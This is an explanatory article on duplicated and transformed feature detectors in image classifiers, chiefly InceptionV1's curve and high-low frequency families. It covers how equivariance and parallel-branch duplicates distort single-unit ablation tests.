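# Duplicated and transformed feature detectors in image classifiers, and how they distort ablation tests

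## Feature families in image classifiers and what ablation is meant to show

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to a category, such as "Siberian husky". Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which are made of layers that each detect patterns in the output of the layer before. Early layers detect edges and colours, and later ones detect things like wheels and dog heads. These pattern detectors form during training, as an algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights to reduce its errors. Researchers who examine a trained network often find several versions of the same detector, rotated, mirrored or enlarged. Such a group is called a feature family. Families make a network easier to describe, because one description covers many detectors, but they complicate ablation, an experiment in which a researcher removes part of a network to find out what that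 part does.

### What convolution copies and what it does not

A convolutional layer receives a grid with several numbers at each position; for a colour photograph these are the red, green and blue intensities. The layer holds a set of kernels, which are small arrays of weights, often 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 positions across. It lays a kernel over one patch of the grid, multiplies each number by the matching weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. It then repeats this at every other position. For kernel o at position (i, j) the result is

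H(o, i, j) = u(o) + Σ K(o, c, a, b) · X(c, i + a, j + b)

where X is the input, K the weights and u the bias, and the sum runs over the input channels c and the offsets a and b within the patch. Most networks then replace negative results with zero, a step known as ReLU. What comes out is a map of where in the image the kernel's pattern occurs. One such map is a channel, and one channel counts as one unit. Many authors say "neuron" for the same thing.

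The weights K do not depend on i and j, so the layer applies the same detector everywhere. Connecting every pixel of a 1,000 by 1,000 image to every position of an equally large output takes 10^12 separate weights, while a small shared kernel needs a few hundred at most, according to *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning. Because the detector is the same everywhere, when the picture moves three pixels to the right, the map does too, apart from effects at the border. A network therefore does not have to learn a second edge detector for the other side of the image.

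Rotation is different because a layer needs a separate unit, with its own weights, to detect a rotated pattern. For example, a 3 by 3 kernel with −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right gives a large value at a vertical edge that is dark on the left and bright on the right. If the image is rotated by 90 degrees, the edge becomes horizontal. Each row of the patch then holds three equal numbers, so the products cancel and the result is zero. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) derives the general rule that applying a kernel to a rotated image gives the same result as applying the inversely rotated kernel to the original image and then rotating the output. A layer also needs separate units to detect a mirrored pattern or one twice the size.

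A designer could instead force a kernel to look the same after every quarter turn. Such a kernel cannot distinguish a vertical edge from a horizontal one, as readers are asked to show in an exercise in Dive into Deep Learning. Four copies of an unconstrained kernel, rotated by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, keep the distinction. Ordinary networks tend to learn something like these rotated copies without being designed to. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, point out that a network without convolution, trained on images, learns edge filters at many positions, orientations and scales. Convolution removes the need for copies at different positions, but the copies at different orientations and scales remain.

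### InceptionV1

Much of the detailed evidence on feature families comes from one network, now usually called InceptionV1, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues introduced as GoogLeNet in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). It was trained on data from the 2014 ImageNet challenge, which had about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories and another 50,000 for validation. A single copy of the network, given one crop of each validation image, left the right category out of its top five guesses 10.07% of the time. The network is small and old by current standards, but it is useful for this kind of work because a group at OpenAI and their collaborators studied it almost unit by unit in Circuits, a series of articles published in the online journal Distill from 2020 onwards.

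The network starts with a few plain convolutional layers. After them come nine blocks, which the Circuits articles label mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a to mixed4e, mixed5a and mixed5b. Each block splits into four parallel branches that read the same input:

- a 1 by 1 convolution
- a 1 by 1 convolution that reduces the number of channels, then a 3 by 3 convolution
- a similar reduction, then a 5 by 5 convolution
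- a pooling step, which keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood, then a 1 by 1 convolution

The block then stacks the four outputs into one list of channels for the next block. In mixed3b the branches contribute 128, 192, 96 and 64 channels, 480 in all, each with a map of 28 by 28 positions. A label such as 3b:379 means channel 379 of mixed3b.

Branches cannot use each other's intermediate results before their outputs join, and they often end up with different kinds of detectors. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) found all 30 of mixed3b's curve-related units in the 5 by 5 branch, which holds only a fifth of the block's units.

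### Features, families and circuits

A feature is a property of the image that a unit, or a weighted combination of units, responds to. The definition includes combinations because some units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, give the example of unit 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. When units are polysemantic, a combination of them may track one property more cleanly than any of them does alone.

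Weights connect the features of one layer to those of the next. A circuit is a set of features and the weights between them. A feature's clients are the later units that take it as input. For example, circle detectors are clients of curve detectors.

The best-studied family is the set of ten curve detectors in mixed3b. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, most strongly at its own orientation. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh et al., 2020) rotated images that excited one of these units and found that its response faded as that of the unit for the next orientation grew. A mixed3b curve detector has positive weights from the simpler curve detectors in mixed3a that share its orientation, laid out along the arc of the curve, and negative weights from those with the opposite orientation. This whole pattern of weights rotates from one mixed3b detector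 to the next.

### Equivariance, worked on ten curve detectors

Mathematicians have a word for this kind of regularity. A function f is equivariant if, for every transformation g in some set,

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

On the left, we transform the image x and then compute f, while on the right we compute f first and then transform the result. The symbol g stands for two operations, one on images and one on activations. They need not resemble each other, but they must combine in the same way, so that two transformations in a row on images match two in a row on activations.

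For the curve detectors, let f(x) be the list of ten activations at one position in the image, in order of preferred orientation: 0°, 36°, 72° and so on up to 324°. Suppose the image has a curve at 72° there. With made-up numbers, the list might be

(0, 2, 9, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

The third unit responds strongly and its two neighbours weakly. Now rotate the image by 36° about that position. The curve lies at 108°, and the list becomes

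(0, 0, 2, 9, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

That list is f(g·x). To get the other side of the equation, we move every entry in the first list one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. This gives the same list, so rotating the picture has permuted the activations. Ten such rotations bring both the picture and the list back to where they began. The set of units is equivariant in this sense, but no single unit is, since the third unit's activation simply went from 9 to 2. Cohen and Welling make the same point about stacks of feature maps from rotated kernels in general.

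Invariance is the special case in which g leaves the output unchanged. The sum of the ten numbers is 13 before and after the rotation, and the largest stays 9, so a later unit that computed either would be invariant to these rotations. Trained networks build invariant units in roughly this way, by combining a family of orientation-specific units. *Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, describes a dog-head circuit in InceptionV1 with two mirrored pathways that span three layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other, and later units combine them into a detector that responds to a dog's head facing either way.

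Real families satisfy the equation only approximately. The ten curve detectors are not evenly spaced as in the example. Cammarata and colleagues found two large gaps and some smaller ones in the range of orientations. Other units, which respond to curves at two orientations, help to fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports another curve feature in one of the gaps, represented by a combination of units rather than a dedicated unit. Some families lack a member altogether. And some of the variations that Olah and colleagues group under equivariance, such as dog heads with long and short snouts, do not correspond to any simple operation on the image.

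The equation can be used to predict the effects of ablation. If the family were exactly equivariant, switching off the third unit and showing a picture would give the same ten activations, shifted by one place, as switching off the fourth unit and showing the picture rotated by 36°. Removing each unit would do the same damage at a different orientation. Accuracy could still fall by different amounts, because some orientations are more common in photographs than others.

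### Ablation as a test of an interpretation

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares ablation to lesion studies in neuroscience, which infer that a brain region contributes to an ability if damage to the region impairs that ability. The procedure is cleaner in a network, because the researcher can run the same images with and without the ablation and compare the two runs. To ablate a unit, the researcher overwrites its activation at every position with a fixed value. Zero is the simplest choice, and the unit's average activation is another. The researcher can then compare the unit's clients, the score for one category, or accuracy over the whole set of images.

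Ablation addresses whether the rest of the network uses a unit's response, and for what. Most other ways of studying a unit establish only what makes it respond. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that a positive ablation result supports the claim that the feature is necessary for the behaviour on the distribution of images tested. The restriction to that distribution is easy to forget, and it causes problems discussed below.

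Ablation can also test a whole explanation. *Zoom In* argues that claims about circuits are falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. Setting a unit to zero has the same effect on later layers as setting all its outgoing weights to zero, so ablation is a blunt way to make such a change. In the dog-head circuit, switching off the left-facing pathway should make the combined unit respond much less to heads facing left and about as much as before to heads facing right. The unit might still respond somewhat to left-facing heads, because signals from some parts of a head reach it by more direct routes and because the left-facing pathway no longer inhibits the right-facing one. If the response to right-facing heads collapsed instead, that would be evidence against the explanation.

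*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists how to grade explanations by their predictions among the field's unsolved problems. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), which replaces internal activations in vision models in a related way, notes that how to interpret such experiments depends on which component researchers replace and how they measure the output.

### When nothing much happens

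Suppose a researcher sets one of the ten curve detectors to zero, runs the classifier on all 50,000 validation images, and sees accuracy fall by 0.1 percentage points, a net loss of 50 correct classifications. This drop has at least three possible explanations.

Curves may not matter much for classification, which would fit with a body of research holding that networks of this kind rely mainly on texture. The curve detectors do feed into later units through sizeable weights, but those units may themselves have little influence on the final answer.

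If ablating a curve detector has little effect, curves may still matter to the classifier, because other units could be detecting them. The neighbouring detectors are the obvious candidates, since a curve that lies between two preferred orientations excites both. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) found something similar in a language model, where intervening on a single unit that tracks a grammatical distinction had a negligible effect on predictions. It interpreted this as "redundancy, not irrelevance", because training had distributed the feature over many units. Whether detectors in a visual family can substitute for one another in this way has to be tested separately.

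The last possibility is that few of the test images needed that detector. Cammarata and colleagues found that unit 3b:379 fires in only 11% of cases across the dataset, and strong responses are far rarer. An average over all images can hide a serious failure in one category. If a network lost one of 1,000 equally common categories completely, its overall accuracy would fall by at most a tenth of a percentage point. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing any one unit lowered overall accuracy by less than 1%. In the layer called conv5, however, the worst loss for a single category was 50%, and for more than half of the units there, removing the unit lowered accuracy on some category by over 10%.

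These explanations predict different results if the researcher removes all ten curve detectors together. If curves do not matter, accuracy should again barely change. If the detectors compensate for one another, accuracy should fall by far more than the sum of the ten separate losses. If each detector handles its own images, the drop should roughly equal that sum, and the errors from each single removal should cluster on pictures with a curve at the angle the removed detector responds to.

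## Finding the rotated, mirrored and scaled copies of a feature

To remove all ten curve detectors together, a researcher has to know which of mixed3b's 480 units they are, and the network has no labels for them. The Circuits researchers found most of the families in InceptionV1 by looking through units by hand, then ran a series of checks on the candidates. The checks progress from quick ones that are only suggestive to more laborious ones that give stronger evidence.

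### Checking a suspected family

The search usually starts with feature visualisation, in which a program takes random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise one unit's activation as far as possible. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) points out that this gives causal evidence, since each pixel departs from noise only because the change made the unit fire more. The program can also generate a batch of images and favour differences between them, which helps to expose a polysemantic unit. For the curve detectors in mixed3b, every image shows a curve, even when the program favours variety. The images for the ten detectors look like one picture at ten orientations, which makes the units candidates for a family of rotated copies.

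An image optimised in this way shows only what activates a unit most strongly, so real photographs are also needed. The strongest examples alone can mislead, so *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* samples images from ten evenly spaced bands of activation between zero and the maximum. For unit 3b:379, one of the Circuits researchers sorted more than 800 images by hand. Clear curves at the unit's preferred orientation gave the highest activations, and curves that were too flat or slightly turned gave weaker ones. Before the ReLU step, values near zero came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs, plus some curves about 45 degrees off. Curves turned further than that gave the most negative values. An opposing curve therefore suppresses the unit, but ReLU changes the negative value to zero, the same activation a blank wall would produce.

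Weak activations are far more common than strong ones, and many come from images with no obvious curve. When activations were weighted by size, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. Some of the rest may be labelling error, because closer analysis found faint curves that the labeller had missed. Ablation removes all of these responses, including the unexplained ones.

The third check tests directly whether the candidates belong to one family. The researcher takes photographs that excite one unit, rotates them in small steps and records the activations of all the candidates. Plotting a unit's response against orientation gives its tuning curve, which for each curve detector is a single, roughly Gaussian bump. For a suspected mirrored pair, the researcher flips the photographs instead.

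These bumps suggest which units might substitute for one another. Ten units spread over 360 degrees are 36 degrees apart on average. A curve halfway between two neighbouring units' preferred orientations is about 18 degrees from each, and excites both. But a curve at one unit's preferred orientation is about 36 degrees from its neighbours' preferences, where their responses have almost disappeared. Units that prefer roughly the opposite orientation do not respond to it at all.

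A photograph combines many properties, so it is hard to tell which one a unit responds to. Many of the images that excite 3b:379 most strongly show clocks, so a sceptic could call it a clock detector. The fourth check uses drawings, in which the researcher can change orientation and radius separately. Plain drawn curves pushed the curve detectors up to 24 standard deviations above their average activation on photographs. The units responded to a wide range of radii, and colour and brightness had little effect. In places, barely visible changes to a drawing shifted the response by several standard deviations, so a full sweep of drawings is needed. The sweep also exposed gaps between the ten units. "Double curve" units, which respond to two orientations, partly fill these gaps.

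### Checking that the weights transform too

Two units can respond to similar images for different reasons, so the last check looks at how the network builds them. Olah and colleagues write the condition as

W(a→b) = W(T(a)→T(b))

a is a unit in one layer, b is a unit in a later layer that takes input from a, and T maps each unit to its transformed partner, for example a curve detector to the one rotated a further 90 degrees. According to the equation, the weight between two units depends only on how they are related, for example on the angle between their preferred orientations. In a convolutional layer, the weight from one channel to another is a small grid of numbers, and this grid has to rotate too.

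Take four curve detectors in mixed3a and four in mixed3b, at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. If we boil each grid down to one made-up number, the weights might be:

| | from 0° | from 90° | from 180° | from 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to 0° | +3 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| to 90° | −1 | +3 | −1 | −2 |
| to 180° | −2 | −1 | +3 | −1 |
| to 270° | −1 | −2 | −1 | +3 |

Each row is the row above moved one place to the right, so someone who understands the first row understands all four. This is why grouping units into families saves so much work. The real weights follow this pattern only roughly, and Olah and colleagues chose four units with unusually clean weights to illustrate it.

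The check is simpler when only one of the two units has an orientation. If the lower unit responds equally at every angle, then T(a) = a, and only the grid rotates from one client to the next. If the client is invariant, then T(b) = b. A circle detector is an invariant client. It takes input from curve detectors at all orientations, each placed where that piece of the circle would be. In an exactly symmetric circuit, every curve detector would contribute equally to the circle detector's response to a complete circle, and removing any one would remove the input from one arc.

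The 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 branches start with a 1 by 1 convolution that reduces the number of channels, so the network doesn't directly store the weights from named units in one block to named units in these branches of the next block. Researchers estimate them by multiplying the weights of the 1 by 1 convolution with those of the larger convolution that follows, which ignores the ReLU in between. The result is a good guide to how the units are connected, but it doesn't give the exact effect of one unit on another.

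### A catalogue of families

These methods have turned up many kinds of copies in InceptionV1. The main ones, following Olah and colleagues, are:

| Family | What differs between members | Where they occur |
|---|---|---|
| Edge and line detectors | Orientation, repeating after 180° | Early layers |
| Curve detectors | Orientation, repeating after 360° | Early layers, cleanest in mixed3b |
| High-low frequency detectors | Orientation, repeating after 360° | mixed3a |
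| Colour contrast detectors | Orientation and hue | Early layers |
| Colour centre-surround detectors | Hue | Up to the seventh or eighth layer |
| Circle detectors | Size | Small in early layers, large in later ones |
| Dog snouts, S-curves, a human beside an animal | Left-right mirroring | Middle layers |

How far a feature can rotate before its family repeats depends on its shape. A line looks the same after half a turn, so a line family covers only 180 degrees, while a curve family covers the full 360. Some detectors of hatched textures repeat after 90 degrees.

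Colour contrast detectors respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. Rotating a green-purple boundary by 180 degrees gives the same picture as swapping green and purple, so combining 8 orientations with 6 hues gives 24 distinct detectors rather than 48.

The members of a family that varies in size are usually in different layers, so a group ablation confined to one layer would miss most of them. For example, small curve detectors feed a small circle detector in mixed3a, and larger ones feed a large circle detector in mixed4a.

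Mixed3a contains fifteen high-low frequency detectors, a type of feature nobody had expected. Each responds to a boundary between fine and smooth texture, such as the edge of a sharply focused hummingbird against a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* tested them on artificial patterns, varying the orientation of the boundary and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit responded mainly to a limited range of orientations, and together they covered all 360 degrees.

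The detectors' weights also passed the last check. The strongest inputs to every detector in the family come from the same two groups of units in the previous layer, one responding to fine textures and the other to coarse ones. At positions where one group excites a detector, the other inhibits it, and this spatial pattern rotates from one detector to the next.

Many of the units that take input from high-low frequency detectors respond similarly whichever side has the fine texture. Of the 20 units in mixed3b with the strongest connections to the family, eight help to detect boundaries, and these give similar weights to two high-low detectors that face opposite ways. A boundary detector can therefore use either one as evidence of a boundary, even though the two respond to different images. If one is removed, the other still does not fire on the images that the removed detector responded to.

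Rotation is the most common transformation in the early layers. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less prominent and horizontally mirrored pairs become common, including the two pathways of the dog-head circuit. This is probably because edges in photographs occur at every angle, while most dogs are upright and may face either left or right.

Since people assembled this catalogue by looking at pictures, they may have seen families that are not there. Olah and colleagues tested their judgement by predicting what a separate network would learn if half of its units had to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half had to be invariant to rotation. They trained this network on ImageNet without tuning it, and its accuracy was very poor, but it still learned counterparts to InceptionV1's curve, boundary, divot and oriented-fur detectors. This is good evidence for the large rotational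 families, but it doesn't test the mirrored ones or borderline members.

### Curve features that no single unit represents

Every check so far starts from a list of units, so none of them can find a feature that exists only as a combination of units. To look for such features, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activations in terms of a larger set of features. If x is the list of activations at one image position, the autoencoder approximates it as

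x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction that specifies how strongly each unit takes part in feature i, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature at this position. The term b is the same for every x. Training penalises active features, so most fᵢ(x) end up at zero.

For mixed3b, the autoencoder was trained only on the 5 by 5 branch, which contains the curve units. Its 5 billion training activations came mostly from positions with large values, so that it would not use its capacity on empty backgrounds. Measuring each learned feature's response to drawn curves gave a tuning curve that could be compared with those of the units. Some features closely matched the known curve detectors. Others filled several of the gaps between them by responding to curves at orientations where no unit did.

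The autoencoder split one double curve unit into two features that each responded to a single curve and a third that still responded to both. The third may be an artifact of the method, since retraining the autoencoder with a heavier penalty on active features lowered that feature's maximum activation and raised those of the two single-curve features. The paper describes itself as a very early report and gives examples rather than a systematic survey. It establishes what the new features respond to, but finding out whether later layers use them separately would require an intervention. Until then, the safer assumption is that the double curve units and other combinations still carry some information about curves after the ten named curve units are set to zero.

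### Finding families automatically

An autoencoder lists features but does not sort them into families. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) introduces a tool for that step. The method makes 32 versions of each ImageNet photograph: 16 rotations, 22.5 degrees apart, and their 16 mirrored counterparts. For a chosen point in the picture, it records mixed3b's activations at the matching point in all 32 versions. A modified sparse autoencoder takes only the activations for the original picture as input and is trained to predict all 32 sets. Each feature it learns therefore has 32 blocks of numbers, which describe how the layer represents that feature after each transformation.

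This makes it possible to compare two features while ignoring orientation. If vᵢ and vⱼ are their full sets of blocks, their similarity is

S(i, j) = max over g of cos(vᵢ, g·vⱼ)

where g runs over the 32 transformations and reorders the blocks accordingly. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. If S is close to 1, one feature is nearly a rotated or mirrored version of the other, and the g that gives the maximum identifies the transformation.

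When Gorton grouped features by this measure, the clusters largely matched the families that people had proposed by hand, and their borders were clearer than those from an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Comparing the blocks within a single feature also recovered its symmetry. A curve feature matched itself only after a full turn, and a line feature after half a turn. The results are encouraging, but they come from one layer of one network, and the quality of the clusters was judged by eye from a two-dimensional map. Gorton gives no count of how many known family members the method finds or misses.

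Later work has questioned whether separate copies are the right thing to look for. In *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Erdogan and Lucic (2025) assume only that some matrix M turns the activations for a picture into those for the same picture rotated by 90 degrees. They fitted such matrices to several networks. For a small convolutional network trained on images of simple shapes, M explained 99.3% of the variance in the rotated activations, compared with 17.6% when they assumed that rotation left the activations unchanged. For a vision transformer, a type of network that cuts the image into patches and lets the patches exchange information, the figures were 98.1% and 95.0%. M's high score is less informative for the transformer because rotation barely changed its activations.

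The autoencoder uses one set of features for all orientations and accounts for rotation with the matrix M. On the shapes, simple classifiers identified what was in the picture more accurately from its output than from the output of group crosscoders or ordinary sparse autoencoders. But because M can mix units freely, it may predict the rotated activations very well even in a layer where no unit has a rotated copy. A good fit is therefore evidence of equivariance, but it doesn't show which units to remove in an ablation test.

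Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, go further and argue that InceptionV1's curve detectors all read from one continuous structure. Their autoencoder learns small blocks of directions where an ordinary one learns single directions, so one feature can take on a range of values. A single block with 16 dimensions stayed active for curves at every orientation, including those between the known units. As a drawn curve turned through 360 degrees, the block's activity traced a closed loop, most of which Fel and colleagues could describe with three components:

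- one that completes one cycle per turn and carries 59% of the variance
- one that completes two cycles, and so is the same for opposite orientations, with 18%
- one that completes three cycles, with 12%

On this account, the number of curve features depends on the tool used to find them. An ordinary sparse autoencoder has to divide the loop into segments, and a larger one could divide it into more.

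I would not conclude from this that the ten units are an illusion.

The rotated copies are separate units with their own outgoing weights, so removing one is a well-defined operation. But if Fel and colleagues are right that the copies form a continuous representation, removing one weakens that representation around a particular angle, by an amount that depends on how much the neighbouring units contribute there.

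### Evidence from other networks

Most of the evidence comes from InceptionV1. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* found the same family of detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. In all three networks, the detectors together covered the full 360 degrees of orientation. These comparisons depend on a person recognising the units, so other researchers have tried to measure copying with a formula.

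Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, search for a rotated partner for every channel. For channel c and rotation g, their score is

E(c, g) = max over c′ of corr(f(g·x)_c, g·f(x)_c′)

The first map inside the brackets is channel c's response to the rotated image. The researchers produce the second by rotating channel c′'s response to the original image. If c′ detects the rotated version of what c detects, the two maps match and their correlation is close to 1. Requiring c′ to be c gives an invariance score. In a layer with high equivariance and low invariance, different channels detect different orientations.

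Bruintjes and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network on three handwritten-digit tasks: classifying upright digits, classifying randomly rotated digits, and classifying rotated digits while also reporting their rotation. Equivariance was much higher than invariance in the early and middle layers and fell with depth. The three tasks gave about the same scores up to the late layers, so the network learned rotated copies even when every digit was upright, presumably because upright digits already contain strokes at many angles. In six larger networks trained on ImageNet, they again found more equivariance than invariance to rotation in the early layers. The four convolutional networks had more rotation equivariance in their intermediate layers than the other two networks.

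The score handles only rotations by multiples of 90 degrees, so it cannot detect copies 36 degrees apart. It also takes the best match among all channels, so a layer with more channels is more likely to produce a good match by chance.

Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, tested for mirrored copies across a whole network at once. They flipped every filter in a trained network from left to right, then reordered the flipped network's channels to match the original as closely as possible. If each filter is symmetric or has a mirrored twin, the two networks should now have nearly the same weights, which is Olah and colleagues' condition applied to every layer. Averaging the weights should then reduce accuracy only slightly. The drop in accuracy, as a share of the two networks' mean accuracy, measures how far the original is from having exact mirrored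 pairs.

Bökman and Kahl trained up to 24 networks of each type on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The networks were VGG11s, a plain convolutional design. The averages were:

| Training | Accuracy | Drop after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| No flipped images | 87.9% | 5.0% |
| Randomly flipped images | 90.1% | 4.0% |
| Flipped images and a penalty when flipping changes the output | 89.2% | 0.2% |
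| Mirrored pairs built into the design | 89.9% | 0.1% |

Adding flipped images to the training data made only a modest difference, so a large part of the mirrored structure must come from the photographs themselves. The penalty made the mirrored pairs almost exact. In ResNet50, a deeper network trained on ImageNet, averaging lowered accuracy by 2.9 or 4.4 percentage points, depending on the training recipe, compared with 20 points in earlier work that merged two separately trained ResNet50s. Four networks trained without category labels did worse, with relative drops of 8% to 17%, although their training also included flipped images.

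The same paper, by Bökman and Kahl, helps explain why symmetry takes the form of copies. It shows that if every layer of a ReLU network is exactly equivariant, a transformation can only swap the units and rescale them by positive factors. For example, ten evenly spaced curve detectors could be exactly equivariant to turns of 36 degrees but only approximately equivariant to turns in between. The continuous loop that Fel and colleagues describe could therefore still hold as an approximation. The paper also gives a case where copies are unnecessary. If an important feature always appears at several orientations in the same image, a network can detect only one of them and still give the same answers on those images after the transformation. A search for the other copies will then find nothing.

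Other designs also show a preference for left-right symmetry. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) examined 64 first-layer filters in networks trained to classify images or to reconstruct them. Left-right equivariance was stronger than up-down equivariance in every case, although the reconstruction networks had some up-down equivariance without being trained for it.

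Even good copies will not match perfectly, partly because of the pixel grid. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) measured how the outputs of hundreds of networks respond to very small shifts and other transformations. It traced much of the equivariance error to aliasing, in which a layer creates detail too fine for its grid and the detail reappears as a false coarser pattern. Layers that shrink the grid and steps such as ReLU both cause aliasing. By this measure, vision transformers were often more equivariant to shifts than convolutional networks, whereas Bruintjes and colleagues found the opposite in intermediate layers using shifts of whole pixels. The two results are compatible, since whole-pixel shifts miss aliasing and a network's output can be stable when its intermediate layers are not. When checking a suspected copy, it helps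 to start with flips and quarter turns, which only rearrange pixels. A turn of 36 degrees requires the software to estimate new pixel values, so a small mismatch may come from that estimate rather than from the units.

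## Finding duplicates in parallel branches and mixed units

Even a thorough search for rotated and mirrored copies can miss duplicates. A layer might have a second detector for the same curve at the same angle, perhaps in another branch or within units that respond mostly to something else. In either case, later layers would still receive the feature after a group ablation meant to remove it.

### Comparing units in different branches

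The simplest way to look for duplicates is to run many images through the network and correlate the units' activations. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, measured the correlation between units i and j as

c(i, j) = E[(Xᵢ − μᵢ)(Xⱼ − μⱼ)] / (σᵢ σⱼ)

where Xᵢ is unit i's activation at a random position in a random image, μᵢ is its mean and σᵢ its standard deviation. E stands for the average over all positions in the ImageNet validation images. The measure ignores scale, so a unit and a copy that always fires twice as strongly have a correlation of 1.

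Li and colleagues mainly wanted to match units between separately trained networks, but the same formula works for two branches of one block because their maps have the same size. Their results show a risk in pairing units one to one. If one branch covers faces with six units and another with five, the sixth face unit gets an almost unrelated partner and looks unique. It is safer to match each unit with its best counterpart, even if several units share the same one. The choice of formula mattered less. When they switched to mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, seven of the eight best matches in the first layer stayed the same.

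Two units can be highly correlated and still detect different things. Olah and colleagues give the example of a fur texture detector and a dog body detector, which could be highly correlated in a dataset full of dogs. Suppose 100 of 1,000 image positions show fur, and at 85 of those the fur belongs to a dog. The fur unit outputs 1 at all 100 positions and 0 elsewhere, while the dog unit outputs 1 at the 85 dog positions and 0 elsewhere. Their correlation is 0.91, even though only the fur unit would respond to a cat.

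A researcher should first look at the images for the 15 positions where the units disagree, since these are more informative than the 985 where they agree. Tuning curves measured on drawings can also reveal differences, because drawings can separate properties that usually occur together in photographs. Two curve detectors in different branches count as duplicates only if they prefer the same orientation, respond to a similar range of radii, and react the same way to changes in colour or brightness.

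The third comparison is between outgoing weights. The next Inception block applies 1 by 1 convolutions to these channels, so each unit has a list of weights that set how strongly it affects each output channel of those convolutions. If two units always have the same activation a, and their lists are w₁ and w₂, together they contribute a · (w₁ + w₂). The two units supply parts of one signal when their lists are similar, but their contributions cancel when the lists have opposite signs, and removing one unit could then have a larger effect than removing both.

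A convincing duplicate has to match on activations, tuning and weights. Similar outgoing weights alone are not enough. For example, two high-low frequency detectors that face opposite ways connect to boundary detectors with similar weights but fire on different images.

### Whether branches duplicate features

In InceptionV1, some families of detectors occur in only one branch, although nothing in the design prevents parallel branches from learning the same detectors. In mixed3b, the 30 curve-related units, which include detectors for circles, spirals and S-shapes as well as plain curves, are all in the 5 by 5 branch, which has only 96 of the block's 480 units. *Branch Specialization* reports a similar case in mixed3a, where all nine units that distinguish black-and-white from colour are in the 5 by 5 branch, which has 32 of 256 units.

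We can work out how likely this would be if training placed units at random. The first curve-related unit would land in the 5 by 5 branch with probability 96/480. That leaves 95 places in the branch out of 479, and so on for all 30:

(96/480) × (95/479) × … × (67/451) ≈ 2 × 10⁻²³

For the nine units in mixed3a, the product is

(32/256) × (31/255) × … × (24/248) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁹

*Branch Specialization* gives looser bounds of 1 in 10²⁰ and 1 in 10⁸, which also follow from raising 1/5 to the 30th power and 1/8 to the ninth. The researchers noticed the clusters before they calculated the odds, so such odds overstate the evidence. But even if they had searched through a thousand combinations of family and branch, the chance of finding a result like the weaker one would be about 1 in 400,000.

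Ruling out chance does not show that the branching caused the clusters. The 5 by 5 branches also have the largest kernels, and curves may be easier to detect with a wide kernel. *Branch Specialization* acknowledges this but responds that mixed3a and mixed3b are adjacent, work at the same scale and contain fairly similar features. If kernel size explained everything, the 5 by 5 branch of mixed3a should contain curve units and that of mixed3b should contain colour units, but neither does. I find this persuasive evidence that kernel size is not the only cause. Wide kernels may still favour certain kinds of features, with something else determining which kind predominates in each block.

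An experiment with identical branches avoids the problem. Brokman and Gilboa (2022), in *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, built a classifier by summing the outputs of 16 copies of a slimmed-down residual network, and trained the copies together on CIFAR-10. The branches differed only in their random starting weights, but they still specialised, and their outputs had low correlations with one another. Some branches contributed almost nothing. On images of horses, deer and large birds, one branch was most confident about close-ups of heads and another about whole bodies.

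Brokman and Gilboa trace this to the way training adjusts the weights. For a weight wₖ in branch k, the gradient, which determines the adjustment, is

∂L/∂wₖ = (∂vₖ/∂wₖ)ᵀ · (dL/df)

Here vₖ is the branch's output, f is the sum of all the outputs and L is the loss, a measure of the network's error. The second factor is the same for every branch, and it approaches zero as the sum approaches the right answer. Once one branch handles an image well, training does little to make the others learn it too. In a toy version with one-unit branches, adding more branches hardly increased the number that were active.

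This is a reason to expect the branches to divide the cases among them, but they could still contain duplicated units. Each of the 16 branches starts from the raw image, so every active branch probably has its own edge detectors. Brokman and Gilboa compared the branches' final outputs and did not look for matching units inside them. The branches of an Inception block are much shorter, and all of them can use the previous block's output, so there is less need to repeat early steps in each branch.

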